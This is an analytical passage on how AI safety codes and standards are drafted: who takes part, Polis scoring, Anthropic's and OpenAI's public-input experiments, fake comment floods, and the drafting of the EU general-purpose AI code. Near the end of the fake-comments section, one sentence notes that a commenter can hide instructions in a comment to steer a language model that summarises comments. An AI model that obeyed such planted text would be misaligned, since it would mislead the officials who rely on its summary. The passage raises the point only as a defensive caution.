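The comparison has limits. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not support the drone text, so the agreement covered only part of the privacy movement. The text is also voluntary and full of phrases such as "reasonable effort".

### Remedies for lopsided participation

Most remedies change who takes part or how much their resources allow them to do. These remedies would not have saved the facial recognition talks, but they may help in the more common case where one side is missing.

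The European Union combines reserved places with public money. A 2012 regulation requires the European standards bodies to encourage participation by small firms and by consumer, environmental and social groups. The European Commission can fund organisations that represent these interests. Their representatives can join committees and comment on drafts, but at CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the AI standards, only the national members vote. The categories of interest groups date from when most standards dealt with physical products, and none is specifically for human rights organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommended funding a broader range of groups. The European experience suggests that a reserved place lets a group join the discussion but gives it little power to stop a bad provision.

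California sets a stricter condition for paying participants. Groups that represent customers in the state's utility regulation can claim their costs, including legal and expert fees, if the regulator finds that they made a substantial contribution to its decision. The utility pays and recovers the money through its charges. This spreads the cost over the millions of people who benefit, which addresses the problem that Olson identified. The scheme has kept specialist consumer groups going for decades. But groups must first find the money to take part, and the regulator decides whose contribution was substantial. A convener of a safety code could pay part of the money in advance and let someone else assess the claims.

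Asking participants to disclose their sponsors is easy, and conveners often treat it as enough. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt this. Advisers examined a jar of coins and then advised other people, who had seen it only briefly, on how much money it held. Some advisers earned more when the others guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Drafting a standard is very different from guessing the value of a jar of coins, and a pen-holder has more time to check a claim, but disclosure alone probably won't correct for bias. It is more useful for judging how many comments are independent. If fifteen of twenty comments come from groups with the same sponsor, the pen-holder can treat those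 fifteen as something closer to one.

Caps limit the share of a group that any one interest can hold. ANSI's rules for American standards have traditionally allowed a single interest category no more than a third of the seats on a body that approves safety standards, and less than a majority on others. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides voting power equally among its economic, social and environmental members, regardless of how many are in each group. A cap prevents companies from deciding the outcome by sending many delegates, but someone has to define the categories, and a consultant who works mainly for developers could be counted as an independent expert. Greenpeace International left the Council in 2018, despite the equal split of votes, because it no longer trusted the certificate to protect forests.

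Random selection deals with self-selection most directly. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019. The organisers wrote to 30,000 addresses, and about 1,750 people, or 6%, replied. The organisers chose 110 of them who together matched the population in age, education, concern about climate change and several other traits, and paid them for each weekend they attended. Matching on concern is important because people who care about a subject are more likely to reply to a letter about it. The method can correct only for traits that the organisers measure. If the people who reply are unusually trusting of experts, for instance, the assembly will be too.

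Random selection suits questions about values more than technical ones. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans for principles that a chatbot should follow.

### Participation without open entry

A convener can also get varied participation from a small group. Mozilla and Columbia University did this when they funded and hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve people first spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists then met to match harms to technical safeguards, identify missing tools and say what stopped developers from using the existing ones.

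The preparation is worth copying because it let participants spend their day together on disagreements and gaps instead of first having to agree on the basic facts. They produced a research agenda, a map of safety tools for open models (models that others can download and adapt) and a plan for work on content filters. François and colleagues report that the recommendations informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025. The group included people from the model developers Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, and from critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute.

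But the participants varied less in opinion than in employer. Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated an open letter in 2023 declaring that openness is "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, and eight of the twenty authors named in the proceedings give an affiliation with one of the two sponsors. The group's conclusion that openness can improve safety is therefore unsurprising. Someone who thinks that developers should not release powerful models at all would want to know how many participants agreed with them. The participants also noted that the field lacks ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part, a gap that a one-day meeting of specialists could not fill.

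### A standards body planned by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent part of 2026 planning a much more closed arrangement, in which the leading developers would set up their own standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers.

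Hassabis gave a practical reason for relying on industry money. The organisation would need substantial funds to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom and called for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, and adopting the same standards as its competitors avoids some of that loss.

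At first the companies wanted the government involved. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the Trump administration might be close to agreeing on a FINRA-style regulator. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to earlier press reports recounted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies then went ahead without federal oversight.

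They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan adds that nobody had said what enforcement powers it would have.

A self-regulatory body without federal oversight lacks much of what makes FINRA work. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this support. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, is less hostile to self-regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation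 Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, he accepts a narrow role for it within a system of public oversight.

Smaller competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". A test that costs several million dollars might ruin a new firm but barely affect Google. Gomez has an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with all three companies, but the danger may still be real.

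Rivals who agree to limit what they sell may also be breaking competition law. Amodei has suggested that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might suit a company in that position even if its concern is sincere.

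Hassabis's case for industry money seems sound for testing, since few others can pay for the computing power, but that doesn't mean the companies should also choose who writes the standards. A compulsory levy could fund an independent body, much as California's utilities pay for their critics. The companies could reply that no such levy exists and that Washington has turned down a milder plan, so the realistic alternative for now may be no common standards. That is a fair argument for letting the companies start, but a weaker one for excluding outsiders, because the companies could open their drafts to public comment and reserve board seats for other interests without waiting for the government.

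As of early December 2026, the Authority seems to be still at the planning stage. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, reportedly to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator described a formal launch in October, but none of the three companies appears to have confirmed it. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA-style organisation among the ideas people had "floated".

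The Authority is also separate from the voluntary accord that the White House signed in September with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Under the accord's first deadlines, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If the accord's and the Authority's timetables both hold, the companies may have to choose their auditors before the Authority has certified any.

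## Collecting and sorting contributions

Once people have agreed to take part, the convener has to collect what they know in a form the pen-holder can use to write the text. A request for written comments brings in arguments and evidence, while a voting platform brings in one-sentence opinions and vote counts. The convener has to choose a method with the next step in mind, because the pen-holder can't reconstruct people's arguments from vote counts.

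### What each channel yields

An open call for written input is easy to start and suits people with a lot to explain. A company can attach test results, and a lawyer can point out a conflict with an existing law. The European Commission issued such a call for its code on general-purpose AI. But respondents usually write without seeing each other's answers, so forty of them may object to the same sentence without showing the drafter which replacement they would all accept. Respondents also tend to propose solutions to problems that nobody has described. Noveck and colleagues suggest opening with three questions that people can answer from experience, even if they could never draft a rule: what the problem is, for whom it is a problem, and why.

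Topic committees produce finished prose. The convener divides the subject into chapters and assigns each to a group of volunteers, who debate the content until they have a text. This takes the volunteers months, and an editor then has to reconcile chapters that overlap or contradict each other.

A workshop is probably the quickest way to find out why people disagree, because participants can ask each other what they mean. The Columbia Convening produced its research agenda with six weeks of preparation and a one-day meeting. However, confident speakers take up more than their share of the time, and the notes often record a conclusion without the reasons for it.

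Contributors to a shared document edit the draft or comment in its margin. Noveck and colleagues recommend annotation platforms of this kind for the drafting stage. Each suggestion is attached to the sentence it concerns, so organizers have much less sorting to do. This works for a few dozen people, but with a few thousand, the margin beside any disputed paragraph becomes unreadable, and the early commenters frame the discussion for everyone after them.

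Platforms on which people vote on each other's statements can handle thousands of participants, each spending only a few minutes. The results show where participants disagree. But a one-sentence statement leaves out the conditions and exceptions that a working rule needs, and voters don't explain their votes.

### Ethically Aligned Design

One of the largest attempts to collect contributions on AI came from IEEE, a professional body that issues technical standards and has, by its own count, over 420,000 members, mostly engineers. In April 2016 it launched an initiative on the ethics of "autonomous and intelligent systems", its preferred term for AI. The initiative's main product, *Ethically Aligned Design*, went through two drafts before the First Edition.

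| Version | Date | Contributors | Contents | Public feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | December 2016 | Over 100 experts | 8 sections, over 80 issues | Over 200 pages |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | More than 250 people | 13 sections, over 120 issues | Over 300 pages |
| First Edition | 2019 | More than 1,000 experts | 11 chapters | Drew on the feedback to both drafts |

A description of version 2 on the website Explore AI Ethics (2017) generously calls it a "crowd-sourced global treatise". Volunteer experts in topic committees wrote the first drafts, and the public could then comment on them. The committees decided what to do with the comments, and the First Edition warns that it does not necessarily incorporate all of them. Joining a committee does seem to have been fairly easy, though.

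Some of IEEE's choices are worth copying. IEEE offered only "candidate recommendations" in both drafts, so readers could see that the matter was still open. It also published the submissions on version 2 in full, changing only the font and spacing, so anyone can compare what people asked for with what the committees did.

The pace was hard on volunteers. Version 1 appeared eight months after the launch, and a committee co-chair recalled on Robohub that most meetings took place by phone on a "very demanding timetable". More than a thousand experts worked on the First Edition, but three committees did not have their chapters ready, and it omits them "for timing reasons". One of the three committees dealt with the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which many people in AI safety consider the most important source of risk.

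IEEE also encouraged the initiative's members to propose formal standards. The First Edition lists fourteen projects, numbered P7000 to P7013, and according to IEEE anyone could join their working groups for free. At least nine had become published standards by 2025, according to IEEE's portfolio of AI standards and its *PARs Under Development*. The published standards cover subjects such as ethical concerns during system design, transparency, algorithmic bias and fail-safe mechanisms. The work was slow. The project on algorithmic bias was under way by December 2017, but its standard is dated 2024.

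It is less clear how many of these standards resulted from the open process. The First Edition names one of the initiative's committees as the inspiration for eight of the fourteen projects, but only five of those eight are among the nine known to have become standards. For the other six projects, it names only the IEEE society that supported the work. IEEE also claimed in a 2025 Business Wire announcement that *Ethically Aligned Design* informed the OECD's AI principles. This is plausible, but many groups were promoting similar principles at the time.

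### ABOUT ML

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, took on a narrower subject in its ABOUT ML project. The project set out to develop best practices for documenting machine-learning systems throughout their life, so that outsiders could find out how developers had built them. The Partnership's *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* describes a process modelled on internet standards. Anyone could join an online discussion at any time, or comment on the first draft, version 0, until 14 September 2019. The Partnership planned to reopen comments on version 1 in January 2020. An expert steering committee advised on revisions.

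The Partnership also sought feedback from people who were unlikely to answer an open call. It worked with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which uses its "Diverse Voices" method to gather feedback on technology policy from communities that drafters seldom consult. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because a documentation template has to make sense both to the engineers who fill it in and to the people the system affects.

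The Partnership later published a reference document from the project, but its influence is hard to separate from that of earlier proposals. Researchers had already suggested "datasheets" for datasets and "model cards" for models by the time version 0 appeared, and developers still use those names. The project also doesn't seem to have settled how to document models and datasets, as NIST was collecting comments on its own templates in 2026, seven years after version 0.

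### How Polis finds agreement between groups

Written comments are hard to add up, and simple votes let a large group override a small one. Polis, an open-source platform, tries to solve both problems. Its best-known use is vTaiwan, an online process for discussing national policy in Taiwan. Noveck and colleagues report that 200,000 people have taken part in vTaiwan and that it has helped to formulate 26 pieces of legislation, on subjects including Uber and online alcohol sales. A Polis consultation works as follows:

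1. The organisers choose a topic and write a few seed statements, each expressing a single opinion, such as "Developers should publish the results of their safety tests".
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on.
3. The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement might count as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Since few people vote on everything, the software fills the gaps with estimates.
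4. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions in which participants differ most. It reduces each person's row of votes to two numbers, which place that person on a map near others who voted alike.
5. A second method, k-means clustering, divides the map into groups. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
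6. For every statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies these estimates together.

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, calls the result group-informed consensus:

group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

Suppose that 140 people vote and the software finds a group of 100 and a group of 40. In the larger group 80 people agree with statement A, and in the smaller group 30 do. For statement B the figures are 98 and 12. Each statement has 110 supporters out of 140, so a simple count can't separate them. Their scores differ a great deal:

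Statement A: (81 / 102) × (31 / 42) ≈ 0.59

Statement B: (99 / 102) × (13 / 42) ≈ 0.30

The added 1 and 2 matter when few people have voted. A group with no votes on a statement gets an estimate of 1/2, and a group whose only vote is in favour gets 2/3 instead of 1.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is meant to let even one small group block a statement if its members are united against it. If all 40 members of the smaller group opposed a statement, its score could not exceed 1/42, or about 0.02, however popular it was with everyone else. This protects minorities, but the minority may be the people a rule would bind. If the 40 were employees of AI developers, they could block any precaution that was expensive for their employers. Group-informed consensus is good at finding statements that few people oppose, but these may be quite different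 from the statements that would prevent accidents.

The scores also depend on how the software draws the groups, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect them. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups, but 0.44 if there are five. A convener therefore shouldn't compare scores from separate consultations or use a fixed score as the threshold for consensus.

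### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis in 2023 to write rules for a chatbot. They trained it with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own draft answers against a list of written principles (the "constitution") and learns to produce answers that better follow them. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's existing list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes what happened when members of the public supplied the principles.

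A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which the company's tools did not cover. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had given unusable data in a pilot. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

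Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, abuse and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Polis found two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. It took statements from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups. Staff merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

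The cut-off made the two texts comparable in length, which was useful for the experiment, but it wasn't based on how much public support a principle ought to have. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work by legal scholars, objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Polis's score is supposed to prevent this, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. If one person in ten in each of two groups has a disability, and they all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and passes easily.

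About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on bad behaviour to avoid.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the random seeds. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test that uses ambiguous questions to reveal stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

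Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models. They rated the company's model 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference "only just statistically significant", though their abstract describes the models as equivalent.

The comparison is a well-controlled test of the two texts, but it is weaker evidence for the value of asking the public. Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves, and the model would presumably have responded in the same way. The researchers also did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Still, the exercise brought up something the company had overlooked. When Anthropic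 released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

OpenAI has since tried a different approach. Early in 2025, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, describes a larger effort to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and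 conspiracy theories.

Asking people to rank actual answers avoids the easy agreement that abstract statements attract, but it gives the organizer more control over the result. In Anthropic's experiment, participants wrote sentences that became principles after light editing, whereas at OpenAI, staff and AI models inferred rules from the rankings. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that heavy automation may leave the process without enough legitimacy.

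Less information is available for 2026. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in, but gives few details.

### Fake and mass comments

Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants, so nobody could swamp the results with thousands of extra replies. An open call has no such protection. In the best-documented case, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments in its 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Four years later, the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

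Both sides benefited from fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality, at about 50 cents each. The marketing companies it hired attached the names of people who had never agreed to take part, and one of them used details from a data breach. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A 19-year-old Californian submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and investigators could not identify the source of over 1.6 million more.

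Even official comment counts can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's website for such consultations, could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report raising one consultation's count this way from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on proposed rules for federal grants, but the true figure was a little over 164,000.

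In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier pointed out that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing ones in bulk. More recent campaigns have used platforms that advertise AI. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against two clean-air rules through one such platform, CiviClick. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied said they had sent nothing. The regulator's board later rejected the rules.

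This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article that calls for full investigations and suggests that the comments swayed the board. The board may have had other reasons for its decision, and the sample was too small to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The case is better evidence that campaigners misused people's names than that AI wrote persuasive arguments. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many comments AI writes, and a meaningful one would be hard to produce because many people use a chatbot to put a genuine concern into better English.

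### Defences and what they cost

Conveners can check identities to filter out false comments. Confirming an email address is easy, but it stops only careless fraudsters. Asking for official documents stops more of them, but it also keeps out employees who want to report a problem at their own company and people who don't trust the convener with their data. A convener can instead ask a random sample of senders whether they wrote the comments submitted in their names. If it contacts 100 senders, all of them answer and 60 deny having written, the true share of false comments is probably between 50% and 70%. In practice many won't answer, and the estimate could be too high because someone whose name was stolen may be more likely to reply than someone who signed a petition and forgot about it. It makes sense to check identity most carefully when a comment's value depends on who wrote it, as with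 a report of an accident at the sender's own laboratory.

Voting platforms need stricter checks against fake accounts than comment forms do. Polis's protection for small groups adds to the risk, because it can let a few dozen fake accounts veto a statement that most voters support. Statement A in the earlier example scored 0.59 with 140 voters. If someone adds 40 fake accounts that all vote against it, it still has the support of 110 out of 180 accounts. But if the software treats the fake accounts as a third group, the score is multiplied by 1/42 and falls to about 0.01. If it puts them in with the smaller group, the score falls to 0.30.

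Grouping duplicates saves reading time. A simple program can split each comment into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and measure how many sequences two comments share. Form letters share nearly all of them, so the pen-holder can read one copy and note how many people sent it. This method can fail if people use AI to reword the letter for each sender. Software that compares meaning instead of wording still catches reworded letters, but it also groups people who reached the same opinion independently. Both methods can hide a sender who added a paragraph about something that went wrong at work. Someone should therefore read whatever differs from the template, since it is often the most useful part.

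A convener might also use a language model to sort and summarise comments. This saves more time, but the model may miss unusual points, and a sender can hide instructions in a comment to influence the summary. The Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Conference, which advises federal agencies on procedure, began studying how agencies process comments, including with "algorithmic tools".

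Weighing arguments instead of counting them removes most of the incentive to flood a consultation, because the thousandth copy of an argument adds nothing to the first. American law already tends toward this approach. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to answer public comments as federal officials, note that agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that very large consultations may contain only a few with useful information. The law review article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* goes further and calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought because it rests on a misunderstanding of what comment periods are for.

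For technical questions, it mostly doesn't matter who sends a sound objection, but somebody still has to find it. At two minutes each, 164,000 comments would take one person about three years of full-time work to read. AI can generate a thousand different arguments as easily as a thousand copies of one, and it can include invented evidence that takes far longer to check than to write. The pen-holder can ask for sources and set aside claims without them, but this disadvantages people who know something from experience compared with those who can afford a research department.

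Weighing arguments also favors lawyers and other experienced writers over people who simply find a risk unacceptable. Surveying a recruited sample is a better way to find out how many people find the risk unacceptable.

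## Writing the text and answering comments

Once the comments are in, the pen-holder has to turn them into one text. Commenters often ask for opposite changes to the same sentence, so the pen-holder has to refuse some of them and, ideally, tell them why.

### From comments to a draft

Suppose a draft code contains the sentence "Developers should have outside experts test their models before release". One company objects that there are too few qualified testers, and a start-up writes that it can't afford them. A charity wants "should" changed to "shall". An academic asks who counts as an outside expert. A careful pen-holder might work like this:

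1. Split every submission into separate requests and attach each one to the clause it concerns.
2. Put the requests about each clause side by side and work out why they conflict. In this example, the shortage of testers is a factual claim that someone can check, the cost is a conflict of interests, and the academic has found a gap in the wording.
3. Rewrite the clause. The new version might say that developers "shall" arrange outside testing, define an outside expert as someone with no financial stake in the developer, and exempt a developer that advertised for a tester and found none.
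4. Record whether each request was accepted, partly accepted, rejected or postponed, with a reason of one or two sentences.
5. Publish the new draft with the changes marked, together with the record.

If the text says that developers should advertise for a tester, an outsider can check whether they did. It would be easier to write that they should arrange testing "where appropriate", and everyone could accept that, but only because each reader can decide what it means. The same dispute would return as soon as a regulator applied the clause.

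Standards committees have long kept records like the one in step 4. ISO's comment form has a row for each comment, with columns for the clause, the proposed change and the committee's response. American federal agencies must answer significant comments when they issue a rule, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. The convener of a voluntary code usually has no such duty and may be tempted to skip the work. At ten minutes each, explaining the decisions on 2,000 requests would take one person about nine weeks.

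### How the EU organised the drafting

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets out in a few broad paragraphs the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the market. All of these providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must document their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice was meant to turn these duties into detailed commitments that a company could follow to show it was complying with the law.

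*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the EU didn't wait for a formal standard. The field was young, and the rules had to apply within a year, sooner than the standards bodies could have finished. The European Commission's AI Office convened the process. According to CSIS, the office first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors and opened the process after public and political pressure.

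On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to help draw up the code. Participants had to sign up by 25 August and meet eligibility conditions. The office also held a consultation, which received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By CSIS's figures, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the plenary, industry 21% and model providers 4%.

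Participants could comment on the text, but 13 independent experts wrote it. The AI Office appointed these experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

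In each round, participants could discuss the draft in their working group and comment in writing. Model providers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's public guide to the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, justified these workshops by calling providers the "main addressees of the Code".

| Version | Published | Comments due | Time to comment | Structure |
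|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | 22 measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas | Commitments, each with measures |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | 2 commitments for all providers, 16 for those with the most capable models |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None | 2 commitments for all providers, 10 for those with the most capable models |

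The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists its drafting principles, such as making measures stricter for more severe risks, which gives commenters a common basis for argument. It also has open questions in boxes next to the measures, so people can see where a comment can still make a difference. The box beside the measure on outside testing, for example, contains questions about who would be an appropriate evaluator and whether small companies would need help.

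The chairs were less good at showing what happened to the comments. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and published the second draft 21 days after the deadline. If the 13 experts had divided the submissions equally, each would have had about 27 to read in that time, while also writing the new draft and meeting with officials.

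The Commission described the revisions only in general terms, as clarifications, added details and better proportionality. In March 2025, it published the third draft with an executive summary and an interactive website (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). These made the draft easier to read, but the Commission didn't connect the changes to particular comments in its announcement.

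The chairs also reorganised the text between versions. Outside testing was Measure 17 in the first draft but had mostly moved to an appendix by the final text. Reorganising may have made the code clearer, but a contributor who wanted to know what had happened to a suggestion had to search each version for the clause. A list matching old clause numbers to new ones would have solved this with little work.

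### Three provisions from draft to draft

The list of systemic risks was among the most disputed parts of the code. The first draft named six that providers would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of AI to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

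The second draft added a weaker category of risks that providers could merely consider. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in confidential papers to ask for discrimination to be moved into this category. The chairs moved it in the third draft, so providers would have to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

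The sequence fits the charge that lobbying changed the text but doesn't prove it. The chairs might have made the change on legal grounds alone, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. If the chairs had published their reason, readers could have judged whether they had a good answer to this objection.

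Opponents of the change had some success later. The final text requires every provider of a highly capable model to assess four risks: weapons of the kinds listed above, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, but providers have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. The list also no longer has a separate entry for automated AI research, a risk that worries many AI safety researchers.

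The requirement for outside testing held up better. In the first draft, the chairs proposed "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", but left open when testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it. Under the final text, providers of highly capable models must use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they search early and find nobody qualified. These exceptions are considerable, and a company has some room to argue that its new model resembles an old one. Still, a regulator can ask for evidence that an exception applied, which would have been difficult with a word like "sufficient".

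The copyright measures changed the most in the companies' favour. Early drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

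EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the final text has five copyright measures. None separately covers datasets obtained from others. But companies didn't get everything they wanted on copyright either. Signatories must respect paywalls, keep their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) away from known piracy sites, and handle complaints from copyright holders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the final version made the rules on complaints and on opting out of data collection worse for its members.

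### Complaints from both sides

Companies complained about both the process and the result. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since providers were about one participant in 25. But the plenary didn't decide the text by vote, and providers could reach the drafters in a way that other participants couldn't. CSIS predicted after the first draft that the most relevant exchanges would probably take place in the providers' workshops, because those companies would have to carry out the measures.

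Critics complained that the code went beyond the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the trade association repeated the complaint about the final text.

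The companies have a point about outside testing. The Act's binding article requires providers to evaluate their models and test them against attack, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The usual reply is that the code is voluntary, and a company can show in another way that it complies with the Act. That reply is weaker if regulators use the code to judge every company, which they seem to have started doing.

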